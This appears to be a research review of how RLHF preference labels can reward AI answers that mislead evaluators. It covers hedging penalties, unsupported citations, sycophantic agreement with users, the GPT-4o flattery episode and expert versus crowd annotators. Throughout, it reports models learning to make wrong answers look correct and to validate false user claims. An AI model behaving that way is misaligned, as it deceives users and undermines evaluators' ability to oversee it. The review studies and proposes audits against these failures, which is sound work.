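Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems with how Wen and colleagues trained their question-answering models. They inspected the code and found that it cut the passages from an average of about 5,000 tokens to about 480. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86–88% of the shortened passages lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward models were given no passage at all. The policy usually couldn't work out the right answer, and the reward model couldn't recognise it, so training could reward little except persuasive argument.

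Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward, using the newer Llama 3.1 and giving both models the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original training. When they kept the new model but shortened the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the full passages seems to explain most of the improvement.

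*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from the original researchers. They argue that shortened inputs are common in popular training software. They also say they withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people who don't have time to check a long article. The original paper doesn't mention shortening the inputs or withholding the passage.

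The critique makes it doubtful that ordinary RLHF has effects this large, since a policy that can find the right answer can often get its reward by giving that answer. But it doesn't overturn the finding that evaluators accepted more of the trained models' wrong answers, which is a warning about training on labels from people who can't check. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human evaluation, so we don't know whether the answers their model still got wrong had become more convincing too. They also didn't repeat the programming experiment, where the code had cut about 30% of the problem descriptions.

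As a control, Wen and colleagues rewarded the same models only for correct answers. Correctness improved, and false positives rose much less than they had with the imperfect rewards. This suggests the problem lies in what the reward can detect rather than in reinforcement learning itself. These models were small by current standards. A stronger model would make fewer mistakes on these tasks, but could also write better arguments for the mistakes it still made.

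### Do annotators mark down hedging?

Annotators might like confident wording or just dislike doubt. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, looked for both tendencies in four public datasets, including HH-RLHF. Emphatic phrases such as "I'm certain" appeared in 2.72% of chosen texts and 2.95% of rejected ones, so annotators showed no preference for emphasis. Hedges such as "I'm not sure" appeared in 4.47% of chosen texts and 5.02% of rejected ones. When annotators compared a hedged text with one written in plain statements, they chose the hedged text 9% less often.

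The penalty for hedging is slight, and part of it may be deserved. When Zhou and colleagues put multiple-choice questions to nine models, 53% of the emphatic answers were correct but only 32% of the hedged ones. Annotators who mark down a hedged answer will therefore often be marking down a wrong one. The comparison of chosen and rejected texts doesn't account for correctness. Also, one of the four datasets is synthetic, so some of its labels may not come from people.

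Removing hedges can still mislead readers, who take a plain statement as a confident one. In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people the opening words of an AI's answers to questions about capital cities. For each question, participants chose whether to rely on the AI or look up the answer later. They relied on the AI about 90% of the time when the opening was emphatic or plain, but only about 10% when it was hedged. If training teaches a model to replace "I think it's" with "It's", users will check far fewer of its mistakes.

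Reward models can penalise hedging much more heavily than people do. Zhou and colleagues tested an older open model whose training data included the same four datasets. Its average score was 4.03 for plain openings, 0.82 for emphatic ones and −1.86 for hedged ones. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a plain opening with the average score would beat a hedged one 99.7% of the time. But the model scored these phrases with no answer attached, unlike the responses it was trained on, so the scores may exaggerate the penalty for a hedge in a full response.

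*One Bias After Another* used complete answers and tested four newer reward models as well as that one. The researchers put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of some answers. They argue that the ideal order, from best to worst, is a direct correct answer, a hedged correct answer, a hedged wrong answer and a direct wrong answer. All five reward models scored direct wrong answers higher than hedged wrong ones. When the hedge was on the correct answer, the models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%. The penalty for hedging evidently persists in recent reward models, though these tests don't show whether human labels caused it.

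### Citations that don't support the claim

Citations let readers check a claim, but they can also make it look already checked. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 12,652 votes on pairs of answers from models that search the web. When they added features of the answers to a Bradley-Terry regression, as LMSYS had done for style, answers with more citations tended to win (a weight of 0.21).

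For about 800 conversations, the researchers also had a language model compare each cited page with the claim it was meant to support. Supporting citations had a weight of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27. If the weights are per standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation ahead on either kind of citation would win about 57% of votes against an otherwise equal answer. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

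Voters may have seen the citations and assumed they were sound. Many of the irrelevant ones led to pages that were only loosely related to the claim or differed subtly from it, so a voter would have had to open and read them to notice. But models that cite many pages may also write more informative answers. Miroyan and colleagues call for controlled experiments to determine the cause.

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) ran such an experiment in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, but measured trust instead of choices. Each of 303 people asked a chatbot ten questions and rated their trust in each short answer from 1 to 10. The researchers randomly assigned each person to see no citations, one or five. Some people got relevant citations, and others got random ones taken from other participants' questions. People trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were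 random, but relevant citations increased trust more. Five citations increased trust no more than one.

Participants inspected the citations of only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any (9.8%), where inspecting included hovering over a link to see its address. When they inspected random citations, their average trust was 7.55, about the same as for answers without citations (7.73). That fits the idea that unchecked citations raise trust and checking them removes the increase. But the people who checked may already have been suspicious.

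The effect of citations is also less certain than the published test suggests, because the test treats each person's ten ratings as independent. If those ratings were correlated at 0.3, the difference between zero, one and five citations would fall just short of statistical significance.

### Why useful cues stop working

Checking an answer takes effort, and most annotators have little reason to do it. Hosking and colleagues told crowdworkers to look up facts on Google or Wikipedia, but paid them £0.60 to check two responses for seven types of error. The median worker earned more than £13 an hour, so they spent under three minutes on each pair. Wen and colleagues' evaluators had the full passage, but at an ordinary reading speed they could read only about a fifth of it in three minutes.

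People in this position look for signs that usually accompany a correct answer, such as a consistent argument, a confident tone or a list of sources. This is reasonable as long as the signs are reliable. Suppose 60 out of 100 answers are correct, and 48 of the correct answers and 12 of the wrong ones sound polished. An annotator who accepts every polished answer and rejects the rest, without checking any, will judge 76 of the 100 correctly.

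The reward model now learns that polished answers win, so training makes the policy polish nearly all its answers, 57 of them correct and 36 wrong. The same annotator accepts these 93 answers, up from 60, but judges only 61 correctly overall, and the false positive rate rises from 30% to 90%. The policy is correct exactly as often as before, but it has learned to make wrong answers look correct because training rewarded polish.

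Even with a bonus for accuracy, checking an answer may not be worth an annotator's time. Wen and colleagues paid an extra $1.50 for a correct judgment about a passage. If checking raised an annotator's accuracy from 76% to 95%, they would earn about 29 cents more per answer, equivalent to just over a minute's pay at $15 an hour. Once polished answers are no more likely to be correct than unpolished ones, a check is worth nearly twice as much. But annotators seldom find out which of their judgments were wrong, so they have no way of knowing that checking has become more valuable.

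Feedback helps people learn how far to trust a model's wording, although they can be slow to correct their first impressions. In a longer version of the capital-city game, Zhou and colleagues told participants after each of 50 questions whether they had been right to rely on the AI. When confident wording always meant a correct answer, participants made the right decision 97% of the time. Another group saw five confident wrong answers among the first 20 questions. Once the wording was reliable, this group made the right decision only 86% of the time, compared with 98% for a group that had seen five needlessly doubtful answers instead.

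### Helping annotators find errors

A longer time limit is the simplest remedy, but none of these studies tested one. There is some indirect evidence that more time would help with the passage questions, because groups of three to five people with no time limit had established the correct answers. Extra time would probably help less with the programs, because the evaluators already had ten minutes and a way to run the code, and their main difficulty was thinking of tests that would expose the errors.

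Asking a separate question about factual accuracy isn't enough. Hosking and colleagues asked one, and crowdworkers still missed most of the errors. But people who had just looked for specific errors gave overall quality scores that were more closely related to almost every type of error than the scores of people who hadn't. A factual question may therefore make annotators give more weight to the errors they notice, without helping them notice many more.

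Google DeepMind had better results when it gave people evidence. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked crowdworkers to check 1,918 sentences from Gemini's responses. Without help, individual workers were right 75.1% of the time and a majority vote 80.6%. An AI fact-checker that searched the web was right 87.7% of the time overall, but only 60.5% on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower. The human majority was right on 71.3% of those sentences.

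The researchers therefore gave those 280 sentences to people and left the rest to the AI, which raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. They chose the 62% cut-off because it gave nearly the best result on these same sentences, so the 1.6-point gain may be slightly overstated. When people could also see the AI's search results and the passages it had selected, overall accuracy reached 91.3%. If the cut-off was the same, people judged about 85% of the difficult sentences correctly. The 71.3% they scored without this help comes from an earlier round, so the evidence may not explain the whole difference.

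Jain and colleagues tested ten kinds of AI help and found that showing workers the AI's verdict, explanation and confidence led them to rely on the AI too much. Search results and quotations, which workers had to interpret themselves, helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong.

Giving annotators a separate search tool differs from showing them the response's own citations, which are part of the answer under review. A policy can learn to add citations that look good, but it doesn't choose the passages a separate tool returns. The tool may still select misleading ones.

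Even evidence stopped making a difference as the workers improved with practice, and the more leading kinds of help began to reduce their accuracy. A developer who introduces such a tool should therefore keep testing some annotators without it. The task was also narrower than most preference labelling, since the workers judged one sentence at a time and didn't have to weigh an error against anything else.

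AI-written critiques could help annotators notice errors they wouldn't think to look for. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems review them. The best system found 71, the worst found 30, and all of them together found 93. In the seven cases that every system missed, Litvak had deleted information from the paper. Annotators who use AI critiques should therefore look for missing information themselves.

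Litvak didn't measure false alarms, which matter just as much to an annotator. Critiques, like answers, can be fluent, confident and wrong. If 20 of 100 answers are wrong and a critic flags 71% of those but also 20% of the correct ones, an annotator who trusts every flag will reject about 14 wrong answers and 16 correct ones.

According to Jain and colleagues, earlier results with AI critics are mixed. OpenAI's CriticGPT, a model that writes critiques, did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. In other work, having two AIs debate the answer helped the human judge only when the debaters had information the judge lacked. Having annotators record their own decision before they see the AI's advice is a promising precaution that can reduce over-reliance.

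An auditor can measure how well any of these aids work by planting answers already known to be correct or wrong. Each question should have four versions of the answer (correct or wrong, and direct or hedged), and each annotator should see only one. If annotators accept more of the direct wrong answers than the hedged ones, confident wording is making errors harder to catch. Detecting a rise from 40% to 50% in the share of wrong answers accepted would take about 390 independent judgments of wrong answers in each tone. The auditor can then find out which aid helps most by randomly giving some annotators more time, search results or a critique, and counting both the wrong answers each group accepts and the correct answers it rejects.

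## Testing whether annotators reward agreement with the user

Annotators may also accept a wrong answer because it repeats what the user said. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model agrees with or validates a user who needs correction, and many have blamed preference labels for it. Annotators do choose the more agreeable response slightly more often than the less agreeable one, but in many of those conversations the user was right, so agreeing was correct.

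### Agreement as a predictor of choices

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, provided the best-known evidence against the labels. They had GPT-4 assess 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. They then fitted a Bayesian logistic regression to the annotators' choices. This works like the regressions described earlier, except that it starts by assuming every weight is probably close to zero and gives a range of plausible values for each.

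The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of choices on held-out comparisons, and a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data predicted about 72%. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the strongest predictors, though not always the strongest. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be preferred. No single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, so a response that matched the user's beliefs would beat an otherwise similar one at most about 56% of the time.

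Truthfulness was one of the 23 features, so the result suggests that agreeing with the user helps a response even after its truthfulness is accounted for. But as in the earlier fact-checker example, some of that effect may come from correct answers that GPT-4 failed to recognise as correct.

Sharma and colleagues also ran an experiment with 266 common misconceptions. For each one, five crowdworkers without internet access compared a response that convincingly agreed with the user and one that corrected the user and explained why. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. On the hardest misconceptions, the reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the sycophantic response higher 45% of the time. It scored the sycophantic response above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time, but that may largely be because it favours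 explanations.

The researchers deliberately made this test hard by using a reward model to pick each sycophantic response from 4,096 attempts. The crowdworkers also didn't hold the misconceptions themselves. Their mistakes are therefore better evidence that people can't always spot a false claim than that they like hearing their own views repeated.

### Separating warranted from unwarranted agreement

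A margin in favour of agreement means little unless we know whether the user was right or wrong. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, made this distinction in three datasets. It sampled up to 50,000 examples from each and kept those in which the user made at least one claim.

A language model then graded the examples. It gave each claim one of seven validity labels, including valid, invalid, contested, unsupported (an empirical claim without good evidence) and unverifiable (such as a personal experience). It also rated each response's agreeability on a seven-step scale from 0 (a strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation). A response counts as inappropriate agreement if it fails to challenge a claim that needs correcting, even if it never says the user is right. In one of the study's examples, a user asks how vaccines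 cause autism, and a reply that calls the science "complex and still debated" counts as agreement because it does not correct the false premise.

The main measure is the share of comparisons in which annotators preferred the more agreeable response, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

| Dataset | Preferred response more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Margin (points) |
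|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Ties were the most common outcome in all three datasets. Excluding ties, the more agreeable response won about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment.

The margins look quite different when the examples are split by whether the user's claim is valid and what it is about. These are three of the study's groups, with margins in percentage points.

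| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

We'd hope to see the result in the first row, because a response that agrees with a true claim is usually better than one that disputes it. The Chatbot Arena figure in the last row is the most worrying. Voters favoured the more agreeable response by 23.4 points when the user made an invalid moral claim, such as that a bad landlord deserves a flood of fake reviews.

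Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that Community Alignment's annotators often penalise validation where it is more likely to be inappropriate. This seems too generous. Annotators who wanted correct answers would clearly favour the less agreeable response when the user is wrong, so a margin near zero is a bad sign. Community Alignment's margin was −2.3, which means its annotators barely favoured correction. Its US annotators preferred the more agreeable response to invalid factual claims by 10.1 points, although that figure comes from only 375 comparisons.

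The study's estimates for small groups are imprecise. It reports any group with more than 100 comparisons. With 100 comparisons, half of them ties, the margin of error is about 14 points either way, so −2.3 could not be distinguished from zero, but +23.4 would still be clearly positive.

Some of the overall preference for agreement may come from annotators disliking unjustified contradiction. In Chatbot Arena, preferred responses were 4.1 points less likely than rejected ones to push back inappropriately, for example by strongly challenging a valid claim. They were only 2.0 points more likely to agree inappropriately. In HH-RLHF, the figures were 2.5 and 2.3 points. A developer who penalised all agreement would therefore discard a reasonable preference along with the harmful one.

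The grader is fairly good at spotting inappropriate agreement. On 299 test examples, it matched the majority view of three of the researchers 92% of the time, and in all 24 mismatches it flagged a response that the majority didn't. Judging which of two responses is more agreeable is harder. When the researchers regraded the HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena pairs with two other models, kappa between the graders was only 0.29 to 0.41 on that question. The overall margins stayed positive with every grader, but this check didn't cover the smaller groups, so the margins for those groups are less certain.

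### Why the annotator's role may matter

The annotators' relationship to the user's claim differed across the datasets. A Chatbot Arena voter is a real user who may believe what they typed and could be embarrassed by a correction. HH-RLHF's crowdworkers were paid to play the part of a user, so a correction would bother them very little. Community Alignment's annotators took part in a project about differences in values, which may have encouraged them to think about what a good response should do.

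The effect of stakes fits this explanation. As the potential harm from wrongly agreeing rose from low to high, the margin favouring agreement grew from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF. The real users in Chatbot Arena may want reassurance most when a decision matters to them, while the paid workers in HH-RLHF may become more careful.

But the datasets also differ in other ways. The user's view of themselves comes up in 37% of the Community Alignment examples and 10% of the Chatbot Arena ones. The two responses in a Chatbot Arena pair usually come from different models, and the more agreeable model may also be better at other things. To isolate the effect of the annotator's role, researchers would need to show the same pairs to people who hold the belief, people asked to imagine holding it, and people asked which response reflects better values.

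Requests for personal advice are useful here because users are judging responses about their own lives. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that preferred responses to such requests are more sycophantic than rejected ones. It defines sycophancy broadly, as protecting the user's self-image, which includes sympathy and indirect wording as well as agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe the differences as small.

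The paper's earlier version, *Social Sycophancy* (2025), breaks down the results further for 1,404 requests from three datasets, most of them from PRISM. Preferred responses offered more emotional validation and used more indirect language. But they were no more likely than rejected responses to accept the user's premises, or to suggest only ways of coping with the situation rather than changing it. So annotators seem to have liked a gentle manner, which is not always a fault, but the results don't show that they preferred responses that left a mistaken premise alone. The labels for 99 of the requests came from UltraFeedback, which uses AI feedback, so they aren't evidence about people.

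### What users reward when the advice is about them

Experiments can show whether agreement itself raises people's ratings. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues ran three such experiments with 2,405 people in total. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. Some talked to a chatbot that endorsed their actions, and others to one that didn't.

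People who talked to the endorsing chatbot rated its responses 0.46 points higher on a seven-point scale, trusted it more, and were more willing to use it again. The confidence interval implies that ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. If so, a random participant from the endorsing group would give a higher rating than one from the other group about 59% of the time.

The endorsement also led people to rate themselves about one point more in the right in the conflict, on a seven-point scale, and made them half a point less willing to make amends. Participants often described sycophantic models as "objective" or "fair", so asking annotators to choose the more objective response may not stop them from favoring sycophantic ones.

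The experiments compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral condition, because the researchers found that people often took neutral replies as approval. Part of the difference in ratings could therefore come from people disliking criticism rather than liking praise. Participants also rated a single chatbot instead of choosing between two responses. Seeing an endorsement and a criticism side by side might make some people suspicious of the endorsement or make the criticism feel harsher.

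On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel anger and encourage impulsive actions, according to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the changes "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal".

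The company's checks also relied heavily on what users liked. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a summary of the episode, reports that some testers found the model slightly "off", but their instructions focused on tone and style and didn't mention sycophancy. OpenAI released the update after positive results from A/B tests, in which different users get different versions of a model. These tests couldn't independently check the thumbs ratings, because users who enjoy validation will tend to approve of it in both.

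The episode is good evidence that adding live user feedback can be risky, but OpenAI changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings. A thumbs-up also records an immediate reaction to one response, and OpenAI blamed the sycophancy on focusing too much on short-term feedback.

### How much preference training adds

Even if annotators favour agreement, models may already be sycophantic before preference training begins. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models on three sycophancy benchmarks after each stage of training. After the models had learned to follow instructions from example responses, but before preference training, their sycophancy scores were at least 92% of their scores after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average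 of 4.2 points, and lowered it or left it unchanged in the others.

This is strong evidence that human labels weren't the main cause of sycophancy in those models, but it doesn't rule out preference labels as a cause in general. The example responses may come from earlier assistants that had learned from preferences, and a developer who trains on live users' ratings could get a larger increase in sycophancy. Preference training also mostly failed to reduce the sycophancy that was already there, though it could have, as Sharma and colleagues point out about Claude 2.

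### Auditing agreement by validity

An auditor can apply the Meta study's approach to any set of comparisons. The auditor first lists the user's claims and labels each one's validity from the prompt alone, since a persuasive response could influence the label. Each claim needs its own label because the study's Chatbot Arena examples contained 2.5 claims on average, and a single label for the whole prompt would often cover both true and false claims. The auditor then scores how far each response agrees with each claim, without knowing which response won. If a language model does the grading, people should check a sample from every group, not just from the whole dataset.

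The auditor then computes the margin for each group. The two datasets in this made-up example have the same overall margin.

| User's claim | Comparisons | Margin in dataset A | Margin in dataset B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 1,200 | +20 | +5 |
| Contested | 400 | 0 | 0 |
| Invalid | 400 | −15 | +30 |
| All | 2,000 | +9 | +9 |

In dataset A, annotators favoured agreement when the user was right and correction when the user was wrong. The overall margin for agreement in that dataset is positive only because most of the claims were true. In dataset B, annotators had little preference for agreement with true claims but strongly favoured agreement with false ones. With 400 comparisons, half of them ties, the margin of error is about 7 points, so chance can't explain the difference on false claims between −15 in dataset A and +30 in dataset B.

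Dataset B needs attention, especially since Shapira and colleagues show mathematically that training can amplify a preference for agreement. Dataset A also poses some risk, because a reward model that can't tell valid claims from invalid ones may learn only that annotators usually prefer agreement, and then reward agreement with users who are wrong. The auditor can test for this by running the trained reward model on new response pairs in which the user's claim is invalid and checking that it scores the corrections higher.

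A large margin on invalid claims doesn't prove that agreement caused the choices, since the agreeable responses may also have been longer, kinder or better written. For each false claim, the auditor could write a correction and an endorsement, each with and without a sympathetic opening. All four responses should be similar in length and equally assertive. If annotators prefer the sympathetic correction to both endorsements, they are rewarding kindness, and the developer can keep that preference. If they choose the endorsement even when both responses are sympathetic, they are rewarding agreement with a false claim or failing to recognise that it is false. Giving half the annotators a reliable fact-check would help distinguish these two explanations, because people who didn't know the claim was false should then switch to the correction.

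## Choosing annotators by expertise

An annotator who doesn't know that a claim is false can't penalize a response for it, so developers often hire subject experts. Besides noticing more errors, experts may want different content in an answer, and they may have professional habits that ordinary users don't share. Their labels can reflect all of these differences, and few studies let us separate them.

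### The same pairs judged by both groups

MultiPref is the best public dataset for comparing experts with ordinary crowdworkers, because two of each judged every pair of responses. The experts had a graduate degree in the relevant domain, according to Kaufmann and colleagues. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) found that the two experts gave different labels on 50.1% of pairs. Agreement across all four annotators is also low, with a weighted kappa of 0.268 (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Diverging Preferences*).

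Jha therefore focused on the 2,885 pairs (out of 10,461) where the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowdworkers. Experts and crowdworkers gave different labels on 23.6% of these pairs, counting a tie as a label, and chose opposite winners on 9.2%.

The 9.2% disagreement between experts and crowdworkers could come entirely from random noise, because two teams of the same kind would also disagree. Suppose annotators choose as the Bradley-Terry model predicts and one response scores 1.5 points higher. If we recruit two teams of two from the same population and keep only the cases where each team agrees internally, the teams will still choose opposite winners about 9% of the time. However, experts and crowdworkers disagreed about as often when the two models were far apart in overall quality as when they were close, and noise should cause fewer disagreements when the models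 are far apart. This is only weak evidence against the noise explanation, because a stronger model doesn't write the better answer every time.

A better test would compare individual annotators. If an expert agrees with a crowdworker as often as with another expert, there is little evidence that the two groups apply different standards.

Switching from crowd labels to expert labels typically moved the win rates of MultiPref's six models by about 2 percentage points but didn't change their ranking. Jha estimates that a shift of that size would change the ranking of ten evenly spaced models 86% of the time. Three AI judges agreed with the crowd majority 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points more often than with the expert majority. Similarly, most of the models in *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) answered questions about contracts more like laypeople than like legal professionals.

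*Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) reports the opposite pattern. On 209 pairs, AI labels matched those of an "expert group" 64% of the time and those of annotators hired from the general public only 44% of the time. These experts were highly educated in-house staff with several rounds of annotation training, and weren't necessarily specialists in the subject of each prompt. Studies use "expert" for both trained annotators and subject specialists, so a dataset's documentation should specify which of them labeled the data.

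### Agreement with researchers

Early RLHF projects compared their labellers' choices with those of the researchers who had designed the task. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes one project in which researchers agreed with each other on about 60% of four-way choices, but with the paid labellers on only 38% or 46%, depending on the task. In a later project, which gave labellers detailed instructions and regular feedback, researchers agreed with the labellers 77% of the time and with each other 73% of the time.

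By comparison, the 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers in HH-RLHF was low. Bai and colleagues had selected workers for the quality of their writing rather than their labels, and didn't expect them to do much fact-checking. The workers often preferred responses containing web links that didn't work. But the largest reward model trained on such labels agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. A reward model learns from many workers at once, so at least some of the disagreement was probably random noise in individual labels.

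These figures mainly measure whether workers understood what the researchers wanted. A researcher can know what "helpful" should mean and still miss an error in a medical answer.

### Detecting errors

Experts' written reasons suggest that they pay more attention to errors. Xu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, hired 13 freelancers in seven fields, each with at least a bachelor's degree in the field. The freelancers compared answers to questions from Reddit and wrote a paragraph explaining each choice. Their agreement, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.40 in economics to 0.65 in history.

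The researchers then compared 50 of the experts' explanations with 50 from crowdworkers on WebGPT, an earlier OpenAI project. Experts mentioned factual accuracy 36 times and crowdworkers 20 times. One expert, for example, rejected an answer that wrongly said blood thinners break up clots. Completeness decided 12 of the experts' choices and 6 of the crowdworkers'.

However, the experts and crowdworkers saw different questions, and the experts' explanations were about three times as long, which left room for more reasons. Length can't explain why the crowdworkers were more likely to cite conciseness and specific detail, which are easier to judge without knowing the subject. The reasons both groups stated can also differ from their real ones.

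Hosking and colleagues provide more direct evidence. Their careful labels revealed many factual errors that crowdworkers had missed, although that advantage may have come from effort as much as knowledge. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), a Polish committee of legal examiners marked exam papers written by AI models and scored a strong paper 29 points above the weakest. GPT-4o, which was given the correct legal analysis, scored the best paper only 5 points above the worst. It largely overlooked the legal and logical weaknesses that the committee had identified.

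*What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) had two experts from a university counselling programme and 94 laypeople look for several behaviours in the same AI replies to people asking for advice or venting. One behaviour was endorsement, which mostly meant agreeing with the user's explanation of events or moral judgment of someone else. The experts agreed well with each other about comforting language (kappa 0.80) but much less about endorsement (0.40, 95% interval 0.04 to 0.64). Laypeople's ratings of endorsement were barely consistent, with a reliability of 0.08 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

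Both experts marked a form of endorsement as present in 30 cases, and the majority of laypeople recognised it in only 18 of them. When both experts marked it absent, the lay majority agreed 86% of the time. The laypeople also rated replies written in the style of a friend and of a therapist as similarly helpful, although the friend-style replies contained more endorsement.

This doesn't prove that the experts were right. Their shared judgment was the standard, so the test couldn't show that they were wrong, and endorsing a user's view is sometimes appropriate. Each response also had only about three lay ratings, so a larger group of lay annotators might have recognised more of the cases.

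### Why agreement is a poor test of expertise

Experts can agree with each other less often than laypeople do and still be better judges. Suppose each pair contains one correct response and one wrong one. Two experts each choose the correct response 75% of the time, with independent mistakes. They agree on 62.5% of pairs, for a kappa of 0.25. Two laypeople can't tell which response is correct, so each independently picks the more polished one 90% of the time. They agree on 82% of pairs, for a kappa of 0.64. If the polished response is correct in only half the pairs, the laypeople are right 50% of the time.

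Agreement among experts also depends on what they are asked to judge. In *LEXam* (2025), three legal experts marked 50 answers to law exam questions, and their marks had an average correlation of 0.70. In *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025), three qualified legal experts judged satisfaction with the outcome of 50 mediation cases, and their average kappa was only 0.344. The two statistics aren't directly comparable, but it makes sense that lawyers agree more about whether an answer applies the law correctly than about whether someone is satisfied.

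An auditor can test whether experts are worth the money by giving experts and non-experts responses with planted errors, like those described earlier, and counting how many of the errors each group finds.

### Wanting different content

When both answers are correct, experts may prefer one for reasons that a beginner wouldn't. *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,571 preferences from 357 clinicians who asked their own medical questions and compared two models' answers. Most were doctors, and 62% had at least five years of licensed experience. The clinicians gave a reason for 153 of their choices. About a third of the reasons concerned depth and detail, and about a fifth concerned accuracy.

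Clinicians may choose the more detailed answer without valuing detail above accuracy, because accuracy can't decide the choice when both answers are accurate. Each clinician chose only between answers to their own questions, so the study has no measure of agreement between clinicians. It also has no lay group for comparison.

Expertise doesn't seem to remove the influence of style. The answers clinicians preferred had a median length of 4,386 characters, compared with 3,804 for the others. In a regression that also included each model's strength and other features of style, length had no significant weight, but bold text and lists did.

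Detail that helps a doctor may make an answer harder for a patient to understand. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated AI answers to medical questions phrased as a patient might ask them. The ChatGPT answers that physicians considered more accurate and complete tended to be harder for laypeople to understand, though this is weak evidence because there were so few raters. The result for Gemini was more reassuring, since laypeople placed more trust in its more accurate answers. Conversely, the general annotators of HelpSteer3 may have liked beginner-friendly explanations that a specialist would skip.

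Experts and laypeople agree on some things. In Xu and colleagues' comparison, ease of understanding was the most common deciding factor for both groups. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), therapists and general users both rated AI answers above answers written by therapists.

### Professional habits

Some expert preferences come from training in a profession's conventions. Creative writing is a good place to look for them, because there's usually no factual error to find. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked 28 experts from leading US creative writing programmes and 516 college-educated general readers to compare short literary passages by AI models and by human writers.

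When the models worked from instructions and a few examples, experts chose the AI passage for its writing quality about 27% of the time and general readers about 57%, as implied by the published odds ratios. The experts also agreed with each other far more than the general readers did (a kappa of 0.41, compared with 0.08). Clichés explained part of the experts' dislike of text that an AI detector could recognise. After the researchers trained a model on each author's complete works, both groups preferred the AI passages, with experts choosing them 58% of the time and general readers 70%.

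The experts may have seen real faults that the general readers missed. But the people who wrote the human passages also served as expert judges (though never of their own work), so the judges and writers had similar training. The experts' agreement could partly reflect what writing programmes teach. Developers might want that taste in a tool for novelists but not in a general assistant.

Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, looked for such differences in 101 readers' ratings of stories and film synopses. They trained a separate model to predict each reader's preferences from 17 features of the text, then grouped readers by which features mattered most. One group, mainly laypeople, gave more weight to readability and rich vocabulary. The other, mainly experts, gave more weight to the development of themes, rhetorical variety and changes in sentiment. However, the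 laypeople and the critics came from different datasets, with different texts and rating questions, which may explain some of the contrast.

Experts' standards can also fail to predict what the public likes. Readers in *Communication styles and reader preferences of LLM- and human-authored COVID-19 information explanations* (2025) consistently preferred AI explanations, even though these scored lower on expert-derived standards for health communication, which covered qualities such as persuasion and alignment with readers' values. The readers seem to have liked the clear structure and neutral tone, which could have made thin content look complete.

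### What developers want from code

For code, the expert is often also the user. Mittal and colleagues studied developers' choices between code completions, between chat answers about code, and between edits to existing code, with about 500 choices of each kind. They had a language model score each pair on qualities such as clarity and error handling, then estimated how much weight those qualities had in the choices of developers and 13 AI judges.

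| Task | Developers gave more weight than AI judges to | Developers gave less weight than AI judges to |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | Explicit, clear code | Functional and logical fit |
| Chat | Detail specific to the problem | Explanations of the code |
| Edit | Explicit, clear code | — |

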